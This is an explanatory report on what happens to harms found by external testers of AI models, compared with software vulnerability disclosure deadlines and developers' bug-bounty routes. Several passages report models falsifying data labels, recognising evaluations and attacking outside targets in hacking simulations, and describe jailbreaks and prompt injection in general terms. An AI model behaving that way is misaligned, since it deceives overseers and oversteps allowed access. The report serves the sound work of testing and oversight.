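# What happens to harms found by external early-access testers of AI models

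## Who the external testers are and what they look for

In external testing, people who do not work for an AI model's developer examine the model, often before the public can use it. Some testers measure what a model can do. Others practise red teaming, which means exposing a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Either kind of work may produce a finding, which is a harm, a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard that the tester has observed and can describe. Safeguards are measures that block or limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or monitoring accounts.

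The practice in its current form dates from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, when the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 of them, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and healthcare. The experts tested early versions in rounds, and OpenAI added safeguards between rounds. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed had earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI used their findings to retrain GPT-4 before the wider launch.

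OpenAI conceded that its choice of testers shaped the results. Most of them had academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they probably favoured the risks that universities and AI firms were already considering. The group for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was broader. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them.

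### The groups of testers

Specialists like these take part as individuals. OpenAI now keeps a standing pool of them called the Red Teaming Network, which its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists alongside several other sources of outside advice.

Evaluation organisations build their own tests and run them on one model after another, which lets them compare releases. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did an early version of this for GPT-4, testing whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that GPT-4 probably could not. The centre's evaluation team later became METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, sabotage and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer did not intend). Its *Scheming research*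 lists assessments of this kind for several OpenAI models. Evaluation organisations usually work under a formal agreement, but they are not always paid. For example, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay.

Some external testers are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023 in areas that affect national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with both in August 2024. A developer can also leave an institute out of pre-release testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first time UK AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before its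 release.

Independent researchers sometimes get early access by applying. In December 2024 OpenAI published *Early access for safety testing*, which invited safety and security researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. OpenAI suggested that researchers build new evaluations or construct controlled demonstrations of serious harm, preferably harm that widely used models could not yet cause. It said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. The invitation included no procedure for acting on what the researchers found.

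Most customers and creators who receive a product early want to know whether it is useful, so they are testers only in a loose sense. They may still run into harms. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card*, which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, has a section on safety lessons from a small group of early users. Praise from early users is more visible. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a manager at the legal software company Harvey commends the model based on "early testing".

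### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. Independent evaluation is open-ended, with an outside team using its own methods and making its own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged evaluations of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things.

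Methodology review suits experiments that outsiders cannot easily run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them into a serious biological or cyber threat. It did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to critique the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI then changed parts of the procedure and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest, so in this case outsiders can see what happened to the advice.

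In expert probing, specialists use the model on realistic tasks from their field and answer a survey about it. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, biology experts invented their own scenarios from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

OpenAI distinguishes red teamers, who attack particular safeguards and supply data for building later evaluations, from expert probers, who judge how useful the model's help would be. In 2023 it still used "red teaming" loosely for several kinds of testing and wrote that it was looking for clearer terms. The distinction affects what happens to a finding, because engineers can try to block an attack that worked for a red teamer, while the developer has to decide how much weight to give an expert prober's judgement.

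*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now also wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, the structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the stated conditions.

### How much a tester can see

What testers find depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from the time available for testing. They divide access to the model into three levels:

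- With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data.
- White-box access opens up the model's internal states in full, and the tester can alter them.

Most outside testing is black-box, but the access testers get varies widely. When a model refuses a request, a tester with only the ordinary interface cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or a safeguard is hiding it, so developers sometimes supply a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful. They may also show testers the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. It can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. When Apollo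 Research tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it wanted to know how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some testers also get access to internal records, including the developer's own test results, details of the training data and the error rates of its filters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning and a wide range of unpublished information. Embedded evaluators go further and work inside the developer, as a team of six did in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

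Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but also raises the risk of leaked trade secrets and takes up the developer's staff time. They think safeguards from other industries can probably contain these problems. There is no agreed minimum level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access and leaves the details open.

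What testers find also depends on which version of the model they test. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, and it may differ from the model the public receives. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. They had the right model, but this left little time to fix any problems. Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time, but later training may remove the problems found or introduce new ones. Developers can address this by providing both, as OpenAI did when it gave assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

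### Kinds of finding

Some findings are ordinary software flaws. Suppose a tester discovers that a chatbot's website lets one customer open another customer's conversations. The fault is in the code around the model, so an engineer can correct it, and anyone can check that the fix works.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. It might be a block of text that, placed before any question about making a biological weapon, gets the model to answer. The developer can train the model to resist that text or add a filter, then retry the attack. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Such repairs tend to reduce successful attacks without eliminating them. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks of a related type on Astra, hiding instructions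 in files, web pages and other material the model reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A dangerous capability may not be a fault that needs correcting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The skill that lets a model break into a system also helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, so a developer will be reluctant to train it away and usually restricts its use instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, which has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, is open to everyone, and Mythos is available to vetted users. Both forms still have the capability, and Anthropic accepts that Fable's filters will block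 some harmless work.

A tendency to deceive is harder to establish, because it shows up as a rate. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More training may lower the rate, but no number of runs without deception proves that the tendency has gone. The model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

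Social and psychological harms are the most diffuse. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 still reinforced social biases at launch, including demeaning associations with marginalised groups. This kind of harm builds up over many answers, each of which may look acceptable on its own. Emotional reliance on a chatbot may not show in a single reply either, so OpenAI now tests for it with long simulated conversations. Developers have to decide what counts as harmful before they can fix these problems, and a crude fix can also do harm. OpenAI gave the example of a filter that allows a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but flags one with queer characters.

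### The path of a finding

After finding a problem, a tester reports it to the developer, whose staff triage it by deciding how serious it is and who should deal with it. The problem is then repaired and the model retested to see whether the repair worked. Somebody may publish the finding, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model. These steps do not always happen in this order. A developer can release a model before the repair is finished, and work on a finding can stop at any stage. At OpenAI, the people who look at test results include model developers, product teams and risk reviewers. OpenAI says it sets priorities by impact, feasibility and its own risk thresholds, and that the remedy may be new instructions for the model, retraining or a safeguard in the product.

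The main public record of this work is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer controls the card, although testers may help write it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR drafted the summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. System cards and similar reports vary a good deal in detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

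The card for GPT-6 Astra has fairly full entries on tests by UK AISI and Apollo. UK AISI placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The entry includes UK AISI's caveat that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have affected its behaviour. Apollo's entry identifies the model as a near-final version and gives the length of the test and how long the testers could see the model's reasoning. Neither entry includes the date OpenAI learned of the results or any change it made because of them.

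## How software security handles a reported vulnerability

The public record of what happens to a reported flaw is fuller in software security. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, keeps an online log of its reports. The log shows, for example, that the team told Samsung about a flaw in Samsung's image software on 21 July 2026 and that Samsung fixed it 77 days later, on 6 October.

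A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to break into a system, steal its data or stop it working. The finder is whoever discovers it, and the vendor is the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the vulnerability to the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, has handled such reports since 1988. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions that the finder keeps asking: what to do with the information, and who else to tell.

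### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image can take over a phone when the owner opens it. The researcher looks up the vendor's security contact, often an email address or a private web form, and sends a report there, because posting it on a public bug tracker would also alert attackers. The report has to give enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the problem. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, a report typically includes the likely impact, the affected versions and the steps that trigger the flaw. Project Zero also includes its publication deadline in its reports.

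The vendor should then acknowledge the report. Some never reply, so the larger programmes have rules for this. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them on to vendors. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, ZDI tries again after five business days and may turn to an intermediary after five more. If all reasonable attempts fail, it may publish the flaw 15 business days after the first contact. CERT/CC can also approach a vendor on a finder's behalf. It tries to verify the report first, and may decline a valid one because the flaw is minor or staff time is short, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

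Next, the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the flaw by following the researcher's steps. If the attack works, they rate the flaw's severity, commonly from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score reflects how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic's published list of flaws found by its Claude models (2026) includes one in the messaging program Rocket.Chat, scored 9.8, that let an outsider bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers.

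The engineers then write a patch. Finders often help, partly because the first patch can fail. Project Zero (2019) recalls several that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. A good patch protects a device only once it is installed. If the flaw is in a chip maker's code, the phone maker has to build the patch into its own update, and then the owner has to install that update. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's policy, called the phone maker's delay the "upstream patch gap".

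The vendor or CERT/CC also files a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. The Rocket.Chat flaw is CVE-2026-29198. A hospital's IT staff can use the number to check that a vendor's notice and their scanning software's warning concern the same flaw. The record also goes into the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. The advisory normally credits the finder. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC names the reporter in its own notices unless the reporter asks to stay anonymous.

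### Standards and deadlines

Two international standards describe how vendors should handle a reported vulnerability. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, including receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work, from verifying a report to developing a fix, releasing it and following up. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a fixed deadline for repairing a flaw.

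Finders and coordinators set the deadlines. CERT/CC publishes the vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the fix requires changing an established technical standard. ZDI allows 120 days and rarely grants extensions.

Project Zero's 90-day deadline is probably the best known. From 2021 until November 2026, the team followed a rule called "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and if it met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the update. Since July 2025, the team has also published an early notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis said the notice was mainly for companies that build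 on the vendor's software and need to know that a fix is coming.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days but kept the early notices. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details gives a false sense of secrecy. With few exceptions, the team now publishes on day 90 regardless of when the vendor releases a fix. If a vendor takes the full 90 days, the details come out 30 days earlier than they would have under the old rule. If it releases a fix on day 47, they come out 13 days later, because the old rule would have put them online on day 77.

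Anthropic followed three days later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline for vendors from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The four programmes now compare as follows:

| Programme | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
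|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish earlier |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 30 days for critical flaws left by a faulty patch |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

### The EU's reporting law

Until recently, reporting a vulnerability was mainly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell connected hardware or software in the EU to report both actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.

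For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer has to submit three reports:

1. An early warning, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation.
2. A fuller notification, within 72 hours of learning of it, with general information and an initial assessment.
3. A final report, no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, describing the flaw, its severity and impact, and the remedy.

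The first two steps are the same for a severe incident, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, each notification goes through one online platform to a national response team, its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, and ENISA itself. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it is slow to do so, the Act allows the response team to inform them instead (EUR-Lex).

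The reporting rules require less than these short deadlines suggest. A researcher's private report about the phone image flaw would not trigger the 24-hour deadline unless somebody was already using the flaw in attacks. The countdown to the final report starts only when a remedy exists, so the manufacturer does not have to produce one by a particular date. For most flaws that outsiders report, the main pressure on the manufacturer still comes from the finder's own deadline.

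Under the Act, anyone may also report a vulnerability to a national response team or to ENISA, and if the vulnerability is being exploited, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. However, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. Manufacturers also have until December 2027 to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

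### Why vendors act

Someone who finds a vulnerability in publicly available software usually has no contract with the vendor and no obligation to it. They delay publication as a courtesy and can publish once the deadline passes. External testers of AI models seldom have this freedom, because they depend on the developer for early access and usually work under an agreement.

Vendors were often slow to fix flaws before researchers set deadlines, which suggests that the threat of publication matters. Project Zero's researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. When the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) introduced a six-month deadline in 2010, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed, some after three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*.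 ZDI staff later wrote that shortening the deadline from 180 to 120 days had helped reduce the time vendors took to fix flaws.

A vendor cannot prevent a flaw's publication by refusing to fix it. Project Zero publishes the technical details, marked "WontFix", with its assessment of the vendor's response. ZDI offers to work with the vendor on a workaround but still publishes the flaw, and plans to include a summary of their correspondence.

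Google has enforced its deadline against some of the largest companies. On 11 January 2015 it published a flaw in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft was due to patch it. The head of Microsoft's security response centre publicly criticised the decision, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The following month Project Zero began allowing vendors up to 14 extra days if they committed to releasing a fix within that time. The new policy has removed this grace period.

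Microsoft complained that publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk. Project Zero traditionally answered that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone with the considerable skill needed to build the rest could probably find another way in. AI has weakened this argument by making attacks much quicker to build. It has also made attackers more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. The vendors Project Zero consulted worried that cutting the deadline suddenly would expose users before companies had learned to repair flaws faster. The team still saw some short-term benefit in waiting, so it is shortening the deadline in stages.

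Project Zero makes exceptions when publication could cause very widespread harm. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that the team kept private for 216 days.

### How often vendors meet the deadline

By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities, and it had published 95 of them without a patch being available. It describes the other 95.5% as fixed under deadline. That figure includes fixes made during the grace period. For the 1,927 vulnerabilities since February 2015, when the grace period began, the breakdown is more precise:

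- Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or 84.5%.
- They fixed another 238 within the 14 extra days.
- Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

By 3 November 2026, the 90 days had run out for 46 of the flaws in that year's log. Vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) on time and three more between days 94 and 101. Six were still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The sample is too small to show that vendors have become slower. Across all 57 reports listed as resolved by that date, the median repair time was 42 days. That figure probably slightly understates the typical repair time, since another 44 reports were still open and within their deadlines.

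Project Zero also credits its deadlines with changing how vendors work. It found that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. The team names neither company, and it has an interest in the policy's success. Its reports are unusually detailed and often go to large companies with security staff, so a volunteer project that receives a vague report could easily take longer.

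### Where the process breaks down

Publication gives finders leverage only if they remain free to publish. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and a company can make silence a condition of payment. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of a non-disclosure agreement before reporting anything. Control over publication depends largely on who runs the bounty. TechTarget contrasted HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose clients are the vendors, with ZDI, which buys flaws from researchers before passing them on and can therefore set its own publication date.

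Some vendors fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic has seen this happen with open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and lets their maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Attackers can learn about the flaw by studying the changed code, while users who haven't been told about it have no particular reason to install the update quickly. For this reason, Project Zero treats a public change to source code as roughly equivalent to disclosure.

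Other vendors announce fixes that do not work, which ZDI staff have called "placebo" patches. ZDI now sets a new deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days for a faulty patch, depending on how serious the flaw is and whether attacks are likely.

Finders also face legal threats. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a temporary court order that stopped three students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a hacker conference. Some places protect finders by law, but the protection tends to be narrow. Since 2016 France has protected people who report flaws in good faith, provided they tell only the national cybersecurity agency. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not increase anyone's liability, but the Act does not protect finders from liability for how they discovered the flaw.

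### The flaws that AI finds

In 2026 the number of reports rose sharply. Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked CVE records from 21 major organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June as in the highest month before that announcement. Epoch AI attributed part of the increase to AI but thought greater interest in looking for bugs might also have contributed. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich said that negotiating with vendors over individual flaws was becoming unmanageable, and the new policy removes most of the need to negotiate.

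Anthropic's own figures show that repair has fallen far behind discovery. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 across 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these reports and patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws, or 12%. That share should rise because many of the reports were recent, but vendors fix a far higher share of the much smaller number of flaws that Project Zero reports.

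Checking the reports is another bottleneck. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, which suggests that most of the flagged flaws deserve attention. But maintainers received more than 3,200 reports without this independent check, in some cases at their own request. The security company VulnCheck found other problems in an earlier version of Anthropic's list, including a flaw that another firm had already discovered and fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had overestimated the severity of some flaws.

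This volume also makes it harder for the finder to keep to its own deadlines. In November Anthropic said that some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, contrary to its policy. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish. To reduce the burden on maintainers, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also commits the company to seek agreement on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and to include a suggested patch where it can.

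### OpenAI as a finder

OpenAI also uses its models to find flaws in other organisations' software, but it does not set a regular deadline for publishing them. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which introduced OpenAI's policy that June, described the timelines as "open-ended by default". OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix and require closer work with maintainers. Under the September 2025 version of the policy, OpenAI does not "commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only after the vendor agrees.

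The policy allows OpenAI to publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor cannot be reached or has not acted diligently, or to protect OpenAI's own interests, its users or the public. OpenAI also generally does not take part in bug bounties, which avoids one common source of confidentiality terms. But a vendor does not know when OpenAI might publish, and nobody outside can tell whether a repair is overdue. In this respect the policy resembles the practice that Project Zero abandoned because fixes took too long.

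There is a reasonable case for waiting, because volunteers who receive hundreds of reports cannot fix everything in 30 days, and publishing unfixed flaws could help attackers. Whether waiting is safe depends largely on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic argues that flaws are now rediscovered too often for a 90-day wait to make sense. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it has not published a rate. OpenAI explained its reasoning in 2025, before the surge in reports, and said it expected its procedures to change substantially as AI automated more security work.

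## How testers report a harm to an AI developer

Someone who finds a software flaw reports it to the vendor's security contact, but someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin may have half a dozen places to report it. Where the report will be accepted depends on who the tester is and on whether the developer considers the problem a security flaw, a safety flaw or a bad answer.

### Routes for invited testers

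Invited testers rarely need a public form to report a harm. An evaluation organisation with an agreement already has a contact at the developer and usually delivers its results in a written report. Specialists in a red-teaming network fill in the surveys or submission forms that come with an assignment. Government institutes deal directly with the developer under their own agreements. OpenAI's agreements with them cover research, testing and evaluation.

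These routes can take findings that no bug bounty would pay for, such as an expert's judgement that the model would help a novice. Any promise of a reply is in a private agreement, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer has to respond. A tester who thinks the contact is not taking a finding seriously may have no one else to report it to.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, said on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, in November 2023 that the safeguards he tested were easy to get past and that OpenAI told testers little about its plans. He consulted a few people he knew in AI safety and then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not yet used the model. He said OpenAI then dropped him from the programme for discussing GPT-4 with outsiders. He also said that the eventual launch was more careful than he had feared. This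 is only his side of the story, but it illustrates how a tester with a single approved contact may break the rules just by asking someone else whether to escalate a finding.

### Public routes

Everyone else depends on the channels that a developer opens to the public. OpenAI (2025) explained how it handles outsiders' security reports in its CVE assignment policy, and OpenAI (2026) later opened a separate bounty for safety problems. Anthropic has a public bug bounty on the platform HackerOne, with terms dating from May 2026. The two companies' main routes compare as follows:

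| Route | Who can use it | What it accepts | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security reports | Anyone acting in good faith | Flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, software or data | OpenAI aims to acknowledge within 3 business days |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | None stated |
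| OpenAI private campaigns | Researchers who apply when one opens | Particular harms, such as biological risks | None stated |
| OpenAI model-behaviour form | Users | Unexpected or unwanted behaviour | None stated |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Anyone not subject to US sanctions | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Acknowledgement within 3 business days |
| Anthropic model-safety email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | None stated |
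| Anthropic thumbs-down button | Users | Inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | None stated |

OpenAI's safety bounty mainly covers problems with agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. A qualifying report might demonstrate prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak their data. The attack has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI has run private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Staff can move a report between the safety and security bounties, so a tester who picks the wrong one should not have to start again.

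Anthropic's bounty requires a working demonstration of the flaw. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. It is unclear whether the three-day promise applies to these emails. It is also easy to find the wrong address, because the bounty's terms give one for jailbreaks and Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments gives another. The copy of the company's usage policy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Anthropic Usage Policy* also includes the second address, next to the instruction about the thumbs-down button.

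Anthropic has also rewarded people it invited to find jailbreaks. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asked researchers experienced in finding jailbreaks to apply by 16 August 2024.

Google's AI bounty defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three, according to a comparison of reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Google directs content violations to other channels. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injection unless the attack reached other users' privileged information. Microsoft also publishes a table that rates the severity of common AI vulnerabilities, so a tester can estimate how seriously the company will take a report.

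### Harmful behaviour outside the scope

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, measured how common such exclusions are. They took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and searched for each company's reporting channel on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

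The researchers then counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type of problem. Companies were most likely to accept problems that resembled ordinary security breaches. They accepted unauthorised access to data in all nine mentions and prompt injection in 10 of 14, compared with harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, jailbreaks in three of 11 and hallucinations in one of seven.

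Companies gave several reasons for the exclusions. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. Meta excluded behaviour that its staff could not consistently reproduce. OpenAI wrote that model safety problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This reasoning has some merit, since bounties work best for flaws that engineers can fix completely. But it makes scope depend more on how easily a company can fix a problem than on how much harm the problem could do. A tester who can reliably extract advice on biological weapons may have to wait for a private campaign or use a channel with no stated commitment to reply, while someone who can read another customer's data can report it directly through the security process.

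The exclusions also cover much of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from a public database. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably over-represents visible harms and misses security flaws that companies fixed quietly.

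The study covered companies' written policies as of August 2025, which may differ from what the companies do. The policy for the coding tool Cursor, for example, had no AI terms, but the company still fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. OpenAI has since added its safety bounty, which covers some issues that its security programme left out.

### Flaws without a public record

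Even a security flaw that OpenAI accepts may leave no public record. OpenAI can add flaws in its own products to the public CVE catalogue. It generally does so for flaws in software it distributes, such as an app that users have to update, but not for flaws on its own servers.

The distinction makes some sense, because a CVE number mainly helps people check whether they have installed a fix, and users have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server. But ChatGPT runs on those servers, so many of the flaws an outsider might find in it will never enter the catalogue. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online model often cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair. Without a public entry, companies with similar products miss a warning, and outsiders may be unable to confirm that a flaw existed or work out how long the repair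 took, as they can from Project Zero's log.

A finder can still publish the details. Once OpenAI has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it offers to agree on a timetable for publication and to credit the finder in any advisory. Until then, it asks the finder to keep the flaw confidential, and its policy sets no deadline for the repair.

The CVE policy excludes model behaviour wherever the model runs, so it would not cover a jailbreak for the downloadable gpt-oss models. OpenAI cannot repair the copies that people already have, so a public warning would be more useful for such a jailbreak than for a flaw on OpenAI's servers.

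### What a flaw report contains

A security report usually has to show that an attack works. A report about a model may also have to show how often the attack works, because people expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If one unwanted email gets through, the developer learns little, but a method for getting any email through is worth acting on.

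They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intent and scope, and propose that developers publish both. The intent is what the model is for. The scope includes its limits and the known problems that the developer does not plan to fix soon. Under their "coordinated flaw disclosure", a report would go through these steps:

1. The tester submits a set of inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the published document.
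2. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
3. If the samples hold up, the developer decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the model's intent.
4. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the tester can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who can examine confidential data that the developer will not show the tester.

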